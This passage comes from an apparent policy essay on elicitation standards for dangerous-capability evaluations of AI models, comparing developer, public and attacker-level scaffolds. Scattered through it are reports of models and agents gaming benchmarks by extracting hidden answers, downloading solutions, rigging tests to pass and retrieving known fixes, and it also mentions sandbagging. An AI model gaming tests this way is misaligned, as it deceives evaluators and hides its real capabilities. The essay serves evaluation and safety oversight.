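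*Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a method for making agents comply with policies, ran into this problem. It set a 10-point margin in advance to check that the method did not make agents less useful, and made 90 paired comparisons, but these came from six variants of the experiment on the same 15 tasks. The average difference was zero, yet four of the six variants failed the test because their confidence intervals were too wide. The paper rightly treats these failures as a lack of data, not as evidence of harm. A regulator would need to make the same distinction, since a developer may fail a floor test because its scaffold is bad or only because its task list is short.

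### Choosing the margin

The 5-point margin is a policy choice, and the number of tasks needed depends heavily on it. In the illustration, a 10-point margin needs about 124 tasks and a 2-point margin about 3,100. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a 2-point margin to compare scaffolds on tests of safety-related behaviour such as bias and sycophancy, on the grounds that no smaller difference could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. It showed equivalence in only 4 of 12 comparisons. In some of the others the gap was clearly real, including one of more than 7 points on a bias benchmark.

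Small gaps are just as hard to detect when researchers compare ways of improving agents. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that detecting a gap of 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, takes 23 independent runs per method, and detecting a gap of 1.2 points takes 181.

A fixed margin in points also fails when scores are close to zero, as they may well be if the developer is claiming inability. On 495 tasks, a scaffold that solved none would pass the 5-point test against a public agent that solved 15, even though those 15 successes would be the experiment's most important result for an inability claim. The statistical test is better suited to moderately difficult tasks, where scores are high enough for a bad scaffold to lower them noticeably. For the dangerous tasks, a reviewer should look at every task that only the public agent solved.

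### Repeated runs

A developer with only 120 tasks can run each of them several times. This helps most when the scaffolds disagree because of luck, since those disagreements would vanish or reverse on another run. Miller shows that repeated runs reduce this source of variance but not the variance that arises because one scaffold suits a task better.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that luck usually accounts for most of the variance in paired comparisons of models. Suppose it accounts for three quarters of the variance here, and the developer runs each task six times in each scaffold, the number METR uses for its time horizons. The variance falls from 0.20 to 0.075 (0.05 + 0.15/6), and the standard error on 120 tasks falls from 4.1 points to 2.5. With equal scores, the lower bound is now -4.1 points, and the scaffold passes. If luck accounts for only half of the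 variance, the bound is -5.1 points and the scaffold narrowly fails.

When luck's share is three quarters, running each task six times instead of once cuts the number of tasks needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing from 495 to about 186. It also takes more computing, with the total across two scaffolds rising from 990 runs to 2,232. That may be worthwhile for dangerous capabilities, because realistic tasks are slow and expensive to write.

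Bjarnason and colleagues found that lowering the temperature doesn't reduce run-to-run variation very well. Scores still varied at temperature zero, and DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal scaffold dropped from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent. In a floor test, both scaffolds' scores might fall together, and the developer would pass with a worse measurement of the model.

A developer could also cheat by adding runs and stopping as soon as the bound clears -5, and would then pass too often. METR's protocol allows evaluators to keep running until a result is clear, but requires a statistical correction for stopping early. Fixing the number of runs beforehand is simpler.

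### Equal budgets and equal rules

The developer's scaffold and the public one should have the same token budget per task. If the developer's gets ten million tokens and the public one gets two million, the test mostly compares budgets. The shared budget should also be large enough that neither scaffold is still improving quickly when it runs out, because otherwise it can favour one design over another. METR's elaborate 2024 scaffold used about twice as many tokens as simpler ones for the same number of steps, because a second model had to read everything too, so a tight cap would have put it at a disadvantage. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code first got the same budget as METR's own agent and then four times as much, to check that the cap had not held it back.

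Evaluators also need to score cheating the same way for both scaffolds. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tasks, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. It believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a public agent might beat the developer's scaffold, or lose to it, mainly because the model cheated more with one of them.

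### Choosing the reference on separate tasks

If the regulator picks the strongest public framework by running several on the same tasks as the floor test, luck will inflate the reference score. If five public frameworks are equally good and disagree with one another as often as in the illustration, the highest scorer on 120 tasks will come out about 3.4 points above its true level on average. A developer's scaffold of the same quality would therefore score about 3.4 points below the reference on average.

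The bias can also run the other way. If a developer tries ten versions of its own scaffold on the test tasks and enters the best one, the score will overstate how good that scaffold is. This does little harm to the dangerous-capability score, since an overestimate is the safer mistake, but it makes a poor scaffold more likely to pass a floor test.

Choosing both scaffolds on separate development tasks removes these biases. METR already chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set before it runs the main test. But the development set must be large enough to tell the candidates apart. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six coding agents and found that, for four of six model set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agent was about as large as the gap between two runs of the same agent. In a related comparison with three runs each, the weaker of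 two agent-model combinations came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

A regulator that picks the reference after three runs may therefore not pick the best framework. But if three runs cannot separate the candidates, any of them will set a similar minimum. The choice matters when the candidates are far apart, as Devstral-2's two scaffolds were, and a few runs are enough to show a gap that large.

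### Stopping at the floor

Critics object that a minimum tends to become a target. A developer that benefits from a low score could build a scaffold that only matches the public one, then stop improving it. The developer would then report that its scaffold met the recognised baseline, and many readers would conclude that the elicitation was adequate.

Checking whether a harness at least matches a public agent can show that the harness is bad, but not that it is good, because matching one agent doesn't show what a better scaffold might achieve.

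METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how far a scaffold can exceed the minimum set by a public framework. METR compared its main scaffold with OpenAI's Codex and with a simple scaffold that compacts its history. It could not run all three on the same set of tasks, but both alternatives seemed to do worse. The estimated time horizon was less than an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with the main scaffold. If METR had stopped once it matched Codex, it would have missed more than half of the horizon it measured with its main scaffold.

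Still, the objection has some force, because a developer that would otherwise have built something much better might well do less once it could cite an official minimum. But the minimum also raises the standard for developers that would otherwise have stopped below it, which takes no effort. METR's protocol points out that most models are trained as helpful assistants and do badly on long autonomous tasks unless someone works on elicitation.

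The minimum therefore works only alongside requirements that can't be met just by using a public agent, such as a written explanation for each failure and an attempt by another team to do better. METR regards a month of failed attempts to improve a model's performance as moderately good evidence that nobody else will find large gains without a major effort, though the team may have missed a simple trick. Matching a public agent is weaker evidence because it requires no search for improvements.

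A regulator can also weaken the developer's incentive to stop improving its scaffold once it matches the public one, by requiring it to run the dangerous tasks in both scaffolds and counting a task as solved if either one solves it. In the illustration with equal scores, each scaffold solves some tasks that the other misses, amounting to 10 per cent of all tasks, so the combined score would be 10 points higher than either alone. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt, but most attackers can also try twice.

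## The case for tracking leaderboard leaders

A regulator that names one framework and version as the minimum has to keep revising its choice, because people keep publishing better scaffolds. Supporters of a moving standard would base the revisions on public leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on a shared set of tasks. A developer would have to keep up with the best published scaffold on the leaderboard.

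The cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues states this view most clearly, though they ask for something milder. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Their example considers the risk that the model could help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy supply. The developer chooses capture-the-flag exercises as proxies for those skills, works out what score would match a more experienced attacker, and reports that the model scored lower.

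The developer then has to show that the low score does not come from underelicitation, either through sandbagging or through what Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation", which occurs when an attacker could foreseeably elicit more from the model than the evaluators did. If the attackers of concern are novices, modest effort may be enough. The most demanding standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, in which evaluators keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large gain.

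Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators continuously monitor leaderboards such as SWE-bench, MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) and Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises), as well as GitHub and preprint sites, to see which enhancements people are applying to similar models already in use. A record of this monitoring would be one piece of evidence in the safety case, along with documentation of the elicitation, independent review of the transcripts and the results of fine-tuning.

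So the template treats leaderboards as a source of techniques. A developer could satisfy it by studying the leading entries and trying their ideas on its own hacking tasks, without matching anybody's score. Making the leader's score a formal standard would be a stricter requirement.

Tracking leaderboard leaders could miss improvements that some actors have reasons to hide. A criminal group with a good hacking scaffold, for example, will not enter it in a public ranking. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their proposal and suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that an unexpected improvement in the real world doesn't make a supposedly safe model dangerous.

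As with a fixed scaffold, lowering the threshold works only if someone can estimate how much the test underestimates the model's capabilities, and the template gives no method for doing so. Leaderboards can help because their history records how much a single model's score rose as people built better scaffolds.

### OpenAI's use of leading scaffolds

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an early estimate of that kind. OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several tests of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. On the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 per cent with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text for the model to 28.3 per cent with one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments must allow for improvements by outsiders, and that evaluations should continue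 after training.

A tenfold range overstates how much a competent evaluator would have missed. In the SWE-agent experiments, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 per cent of 300 tasks with only a bare shell, so the leader scored about 2.5 times as high as a minimal agent. Even so, the first entries on the leaderboard date from October 2023, less than a year before OpenAI's post.

The rise may have continued. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), which catalogued the entries on two SWE-bench leaderboards up to September 2025, lists a Lite entry that scored 48.7 per cent with GPT-4 as its only model. The paper's label may cover more than one version of GPT-4, so the comparison with 28.3 per cent is loose, but it suggests that a threshold set in August 2024 with no allowance for later scaffolds would have been too high.

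OpenAI also ran its own tests in several open-source scaffolds that had done well on the leaderboards. GPT-4o did best in Agentless, where it solved 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, up from 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench. The score doubled because the set of tasks changed, not because the scaffold improved. OpenAI had asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, and it rejected 68.3 per cent of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. Scores also rose within individual difficulty categories, so the new set was not merely easier.

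The scaffold can change a model's score even when the tasks stay the same. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that GPT-4o scored 23 per cent on the Verified set with SWE-agent and 33.2 per cent with Agentless. An evaluator who used only SWE-agent, a respectable choice at the time, would have recorded a score about ten points lower than with Agentless.

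OpenAI ran each scaffold once, using default settings or those closest to the documentation. Following a leaderboard this way takes little engineering and reveals large gaps, but it does not measure what any scaffold could do after tuning for the model.

### The gap between leading and minimal scaffolds

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, plots several years of SWE-bench scores for the strongest model of each period, both in a simple ReAct agent and in the best scaffold built outside AISI. Scores were consistently higher with the outside scaffold.

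The best argument for tracking leaderboard leaders applies to claims that a model lacks a capability. Historically, a new model in the simple agent scored lower than the previous generation's model in the best scaffold. An evaluator who tested the new model in the simple agent would therefore have reported a lower score than the public could already get from an older model.

AISI found the largest gap in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". AISI doesn't specify whether this means 40 percentage points or a relative gain of 40 per cent, and the chart in its report has an axis from 0 to 100 per cent but no printed values for the two lines. If the best agent had scored 60 per cent, the simple agent would have scored 20 per cent on the first reading and about 43 per cent on the second. The simple agent would have understated the model's capability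 in both cases, but by more than twice as much in the first.

AISI's latest tests showed signs that the lines were converging. AISI could not tell whether newer models need less help from a scaffold, the benchmark was running out of tasks that could separate the lines, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. A developer that stopped tracking leaders because of the convergence would be assuming that the first explanation is right.

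Part of the gap also arises because the upper line shows only the best result from many entries, and some entries reach the top through luck or tuning on the benchmark.

### Closed, combined and costly leaders

A leading entry may be impossible for anyone else to run because its code is closed. In September 2025, 82 of the 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified were open source. The leader, from the software company EPAM, was closed and scored 76.8 per cent. The best open entry scored 75.2 per cent, so a regulator that considered only open code could still have chosen an entry within two points of the leader.

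Closed code is often a bigger obstacle for reviewers than for attackers. Many entries come from commercial products, and Martinez and Franch found that entries linked to publicly available products had a median score of 55.8 per cent on Verified, compared with 39.6 per cent for non-commercial tools. An attacker can buy such a product, but a developer may not be able to put an unreleased model into a rival's product or learn much about how it works. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) noted that submitters did not have to provide detailed documentation, which left the design of many entries unclear.

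According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions since 18 November 2025, and their methods must be open source and come with a peer-reviewed publication. This should make new entries easier to reproduce. But companies had supplied 74 of the 133 earlier entries and most of the top scores, and methods awaiting peer review may be months old by the time they appear on the leaderboard.

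Leaderboards also rank combinations of scaffold and model, so the top entry does not necessarily contain the best scaffold for the model under test. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4 per cent in Terminus 2, a plain command-line scaffold, and 66.3 per cent in Google's own Gemini CLI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in Anthropic's own Claude Code, at 69.7 per cent, than in Terminus 2, at 66.1 per cent, though that gap is within the stated margins of error. A developer would therefore have to try several highly ranked scaffolds with its own model.

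Some leading agents combine several models. ByteDance's TRAE reached 75.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with three Anthropic models and one from Google. A developer could replace all four with its own model, but the result would no longer be the system that earned the score. It could instead use its own model alongside the existing ones, as an attacker might, and the test would then measure what the new model adds to tools that people already have.

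Brand and Denain raise two more problems. A scaffold optimised for SWE-bench Verified may not work as well elsewhere. Some scaffolds generate several solutions and select the best, which raises both the score and the cost, so a ranking by score alone favours more expensive scaffolds.

The template's definition of underelicitation suggests a way to account for cost. It describes a technical non-expert with at most $1,000 and several weeks for an attack, and a moderately resourced state that spends up to $1–10 million. For each attacker, the relevant leader is the best scaffold they could afford to run. A leaderboard would have to publish costs along with scores to be much use for this, and the evaluator would still have to estimate what the same scaffold costs on a hacking task.

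### Entries that cheated

Terminal-Bench has published the most detailed account of cheating by leaderboard entrants. In September 2025, its team withdrew the score of OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, because the submission had changed the time limits (Terminal-Bench, 2025). The team believed that the company had acted in good faith. Terminal-Bench later reported that OB-1 had also stored encrypted solutions inside its program. The team removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

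The notice describes two other cases. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder as part of its set-up, which the company called an accident. ForgeCode's agent begins by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team removed Pilot and scored the affected ForgeCode runs as zero. Entrants must now supply a full record of every successful run, and an AI judge checks these records for answers the agent looked up.

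A check for copying on SWE-bench found much less. In November 2025, a SWE-bench maintainer compared the submissions with the reference fixes (SWE-bench, 2025). On average, 6.7 per cent of the solutions in a Verified entry contained the exact reference fix, and no entry exceeded 13 per cent except Honeycomb, at 78.7 per cent. Honeycomb's file held 2,236 solutions instead of 500, and the maintainer attributed the anomaly to a submission error. For the 500 tasks that counted, its match rate was 3.2 per cent.

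This check catches only verbatim copying. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to expose weaknesses in SWE-bench Verified. The agent scored 100 per cent by inserting code that made every test report a pass. Its solutions did not have to resemble the reference fixes, so a similarity check could have missed them.

The harm from an undetected cheat depends on how the regulator uses the leaderboard. If the developer has to match the leader's score, cheating makes the required score too high, which is unfair to the developer but errs on the side of caution. If the developer has to run the leading scaffold on dangerous tasks, cheating can make the evaluation understate the model's ability. A scaffold that reached first place by finding published answers may do badly on a private hacking task that has none, and a tenth-place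 scaffold that didn't cheat might have revealed more.

Looking things up is not always cheating, since real attackers also use the internet. NIST, the US standards agency, counts it as cheating when an agent uses information that would not be available in the real situation the test is meant to imitate. A hacker can read about a known software flaw but would not find a published walkthrough of the target's network. An audit cited by *Every Model Cheats* found that agents had searched for public solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 per cent) on Cybench, the hacking benchmark in the template's list.

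### The benchmark wears out

Even a leaderboard without cheating eventually stops measuring progress. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create 18 months earlier. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

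OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the code, for instance by requiring a function name that was not in the problem description. Others checked for features that were not in the description.

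That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent, and the leaders were already within a few points of it. Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were faulty, so even careful outside reviewers had overestimated the highest legitimate score.

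Some models already knew details of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes to supply a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

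OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder leaks in it. Jain soon reported a different problem with the new benchmark in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63 per cent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and others came from the project's stored history. When Jain's team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and promotes its own private benchmark, but the results did not favour Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, whose score fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

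A defender of leaderboards could answer that a reference needs only the right ranking, which may hold even when the scores are wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).

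Leaked answers seem to change rankings much more than faulty tasks do, because agents differ in how readily they look for leaks. In Jain's results for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among 18 set-ups once the leaks were closed. The score of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting barely changed, but it rose from fifteenth to eighth. These are rankings of models, but a scaffold with a better web-search tool could gain the same false advantage.

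Keeping a leaderboard trustworthy therefore takes continual auditing, and the auditors have to make fine distinctions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. It classes an unearned pass as reward hacking only if the record shows a concrete way around the test, a knowing choice to use it (not required if the act is itself deceptive), and an actual or intended effect on the grade. Other unearned passes go into a separate category. A regulator choosing a reference would want to discount both kinds, since neither shows that the scaffold elicited the skill being tested.

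Rankings that run every model in the same scaffold, such as SWE-bench's "bash only" list, cannot be used to identify the best scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has the same limitation because it runs every model in Terminus 2. A regulator that wanted to track scaffolds might have to pay for its own leaderboard.

### What software repair says about danger

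SWE-bench was a reasonable choice for OpenAI in 2024 because the risk being assessed was autonomy, which included software engineering. Even so, OpenAI warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that risk.

For other dangers the connection is weaker. According to Brand and Denain, an experienced engineer could complete about 90 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour, and only three tasks would take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a web framework. The agent gets a clear description of a fault in well-known code and makes a small change, typically of 5 to 14 lines. Success on such tasks is some evidence that an agent can find flaws in source code, since both require reading a large program and working out why it misbehaves. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can break into a network, where it may have no source code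 and must keep track of machines and passwords over a long run.

The best scaffolds for repair may also rely on conditions that an attacker lacks. A repair scaffold can write ten candidate fixes, test them all and discard the failures at no risk, but an attacker who tries ten ways into a live system may set off an alarm with the first. Biology tests also use different tools. AISI's tests of plasmid design, in which a model assembles the sequence of a circular piece of DNA, provide web search and bioinformatics packages, and a ranking of repair agents doesn't show how well a scaffold handles those.

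The top score on a repair leaderboard is a poor target for a hacking evaluation, but some techniques should carry over, such as better ways to shorten the history or recover from a failed command. This supports the template's original, milder proposal that evaluators take ideas from leaderboards and test them on the dangerous tasks.

### How often to update the reference

Replacing the reference whenever the top entry changed would mostly mean responding to chance differences in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.4 per cent in June 2025 to 76.8 per cent in August. If two entries disagree on 20 per cent of the 500 tasks, as in the earlier illustration, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2 points, so the 2.4-point rise could easily have been due to chance. At that level of disagreement, a new scaffold would need to lead the old one by about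 3.3 points, with the same model in both, before a regulator could be reasonably confident that it was better.

Waiting too long to update the reference is also risky. GPT-4's best score on SWE-bench Lite reached 28.3 per cent within a year of the first entries, and a reference fixed at the start of that year would have missed most of the gain. By late 2025, when AISI's two lines were converging, a year's delay would probably have mattered much less. A sensible interval therefore depends on how fast scaffolds are improving, which the regulator can estimate by periodically comparing the current reference with a few new candidates.

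Each change to the reference also means more testing for developers, because a better scaffold may undermine claims that models already on sale lack dangerous capabilities. If a developer offers five models and the regulator updates the reference every quarter, the developer faces 20 rounds of dangerous-capability testing a year. The developer could reduce that number by first trying each model with the new scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then repeating the full evaluation only for models that improve noticeably.

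The regulator would also have to replace the benchmark occasionally. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's analysis, now labels it "flawed". Terminal-Bench 2.1 may have lasted even less time. Its leaderboard has entries from May 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4 per cent in the company's Codex CLI. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page now lists the benchmark as archived. Scores on the old and new benchmarks would not be comparable, so the regulator would have to run the existing reference scaffold on the new benchmark before it could tell whether a new leader was better.

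## The case for judging harnesses by what a capable attacker could build

A reference taken from a leaderboard misses the scaffolds that attackers keep private, however often a regulator updates it. An attacker can also tailor a scaffold to one kind of target instead of building it for general use. On the fourth view, matching public code is therefore weak evidence that a harness is strong enough. The developer should work out what the attacker in its own risk assessment could build around the model, and use a harness that gets at least as much out of the model.

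This view follows closely from the meaning of an inability claim, which covers every scaffold the attacker could use. Those scaffolds include public frameworks, so public frameworks still set a minimum standard. The dispute is about how much a given attacker could improve on them.

### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states this standard most explicitly. It is the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission planned to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

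Companies that sign the code must evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and must also "match the expected use context", for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tools. The glossary defines best practice as whatever developers accept as best at the time, and the state of the art as something beyond that, so a company can't satisfy the chapter just by doing what its competitors do.

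The chapter names no public framework, but its clause on expected use could cover one. A company has to consider the systems that people already build around similar models if it knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. The developer of a coding model would struggle to rule out use in OpenHands. If it could not, it would have to match OpenHands as a case of ordinary use, whatever it believed about attackers.

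OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets a similar aim. OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", so it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and "the best presently-available scaffolds". The methods also depend on what access an attacker would have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for example, its evaluators should fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. In a separate document relating its practices to the EU code and Californian law, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

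The phrase "presently-available" doesn't specify who must be able to get the scaffold. If it means available to the public, OpenAI has committed to something like tracking the scaffolds that lead the leaderboards. If it includes whatever OpenAI's own engineers could build, the commitment is closer to matching what an attacker could build. The stated aim favours the second reading, but a company that followed the first could plausibly say it had complied.

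Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Its original policy set specific amounts, such as using 1 per cent of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, it replaced these with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no elicitation requirement. Anthropic instead promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning in regular reports. The policy's definitions of dangerous capabilities still refer to attackers. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities.

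None of these provisions names a public framework, so a developer could meet all of them without running OpenHands or Inspect's ReAct agent, provided it had some other reason to think its harness was good enough.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) presents the EU requirement alongside the elicitation measures that eight developers, including Google DeepMind, reported for their models. These include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. To judge whether such measures match what an attacker could do, readers also need to know which attacker the developer had in mind.

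### A private scaffold that changed the picture

OpenAI's January 2025 results for its o3-mini model show how far a private scaffold can outperform a public one. The company tested the model on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as part of the autonomy tests under the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2025). The model solved 39 per cent of the tasks in Agentless, a public scaffold with a fixed repair pipeline, and 61 per cent in an internal scaffold that let it edit files and debug its work step by step.

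The difference comes to about 105 tasks, and it reverses the comparison with OpenAI's older o1 model, which scored 48 per cent in Agentless. An evaluator who had only the public scaffold would have concluded that o3-mini was weaker than o1 at this kind of work.

The private scaffold probably affected the risk rating too. o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, and the system card attributes the rise to its performance on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI does not say which of the two scores it relied on, but it is very unlikely to have been the 39 per cent, because o1 had scored higher without being rated Medium. The rating made little practical difference in this instance, because OpenAI's framework allowed it to release models rated Medium.

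The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran the internal scaffold on a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that differed slightly from the launch candidate it ran in Agentless. That difference seems unlikely to account for the full 22-point gap, though one checkpoint may have been better at using tools.

OpenAI also handled invalid patches differently in the two scaffolds. In Agentless, the model had five tries at each task, and OpenAI averaged only over the tries that produced a valid (non-empty) patch. If all five were invalid, the task counted as a failure. In the internal scaffold, OpenAI averaged over four tries and reported that errors had little effect on the result. If the model left two of its five Agentless patches empty and got two of the other three right, it would score 67 per cent on that task, compared with 40 per cent if every try counted. The Agentless rule can only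 raise the score, so it does not explain the gap and may well have narrowed it.

The choice of public scaffold is a bigger limitation, because by January 2025 some public scaffolds gave the model more freedom than Agentless did. The case shows that a developer could match a respectable public scaffold and still miss a third of what its model could do, but the best public agent might have missed less.

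OpenAI's own harness did badly on another test in the same system card, where o3-mini scored zero at reproducing code changes that OpenAI employees had made. OpenAI suspected that the model had trouble following instructions and was confused about the format of tool calls. The model kept trying to use a bash tool that did not exist, despite repeated feedback, and the long conversations that resulted probably hurt its performance further. METR would presumably call much of this a spurious failure.

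That zero was part of OpenAI's evidence that o3-mini lacked the abilities needed for a High rating. OpenAI cited poor results on tests of real-world machine-learning research, and it listed this test as one of them. Yet OpenAI itself thought the score was too low. It does warn that all its results are lower bounds, but a developer's scaffold is not a good stand-in for an attacker's just because it is private.

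### A public scaffold that beat the developer's

Three months before the o3-mini results, a public scaffold had outscored a developer's own scaffold. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) compared two SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries that used the same version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands, the public scaffold, solved 53 per cent of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic's scaffold solved 49 per cent.

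Both scaffolds solved 205 tasks. OpenHands alone solved 60 more, and Anthropic's scaffold alone solved 40 more. They therefore disagreed on 20 per cent of the tasks, the same share as in the earlier floor-test example, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. OpenHands's 4-point lead is borderline statistically significant.

The developer's own scaffold would have failed a floor test with a margin of 5 points, because the lower confidence bound is about -7.3 points. But the result isn't strong enough to conclude that OpenHands was the better scaffold.

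The two scaffolds were also closely related, and their entries are dated a week apart. OpenHands reused Anthropic's published prompt and file-editing tool, and Ganhotra found that it differed mainly in an extra system message and in how it described the command-line tool. The OpenHands prompt also contained a mistake that made the model look for a folder that did not exist.

An outside team combined what the developer had published with its own software and had something about as good within days. For anyone worried about attackers, that speed is at least as interesting as the scores. Attackers can start from public code in the same way, so even a private scaffold may get much of its strength from a public one.

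An attacker can also use both scaffolds. Between them, they solved 305 of the 500 tasks, or 61 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for OpenHands alone, though part of that gain comes from having a second try.

The two cases give little support to a general rule about public and private scaffolds. The private scaffold scored 22 points higher than a rigid public pipeline in one case, and 4 points lower than a flexible public agent that had borrowed from it in the other. Both cases concern software repair, so they can't show how far a specialised hacking scaffold might outperform a general one.

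### Nobody can run an unknown scaffold

If a regulator uses a capable attacker as its reference, it loses the main advantage of public code, which is that people can run it. A reviewer can't compare a developer's harness with a scaffold that only a criminal group has seen. If a developer reports that its elicitation matches a capable attacker's, the reviewer has to judge how well the developer guessed what such an attacker could build.

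The companies' published policies do not help much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, points out that the framework "does not discuss details of the capability evals". A promise to use the best available scaffolds is hard to verify unless the company says which scaffolds it tried. The EU chapter goes somewhat further, because companies that rely on a method as state of the art must be able to justify that choice to the AI Office, which oversees these rules. Officials can then examine the reasoning, but they still have no attacker's scaffold to test it against.

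The standard also sets no limit on how good the harness must be, because a richer or more patient attacker might build a better one than the evaluators did. OpenAI accepts this when it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If the attacker can be anyone, no amount of testing will establish that a model lacks a capability.

If the rule sets no stopping point, developers will choose their own, probably an early one. They could therefore do less work under an open-ended duty to match a capable attacker than under a modest duty to match OpenHands, because a developer that falls short of OpenHands can be caught.

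### Naming the attacker

Defenders of the standard can answer both objections by specifying exactly who the attacker is. The EU chapter's glossary already contains a suitable description, although its appendix on elicitation doesn't use it. It describes a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The cyber safety case template specifies attackers in much the same way, including a state team and a novice with $1,000.

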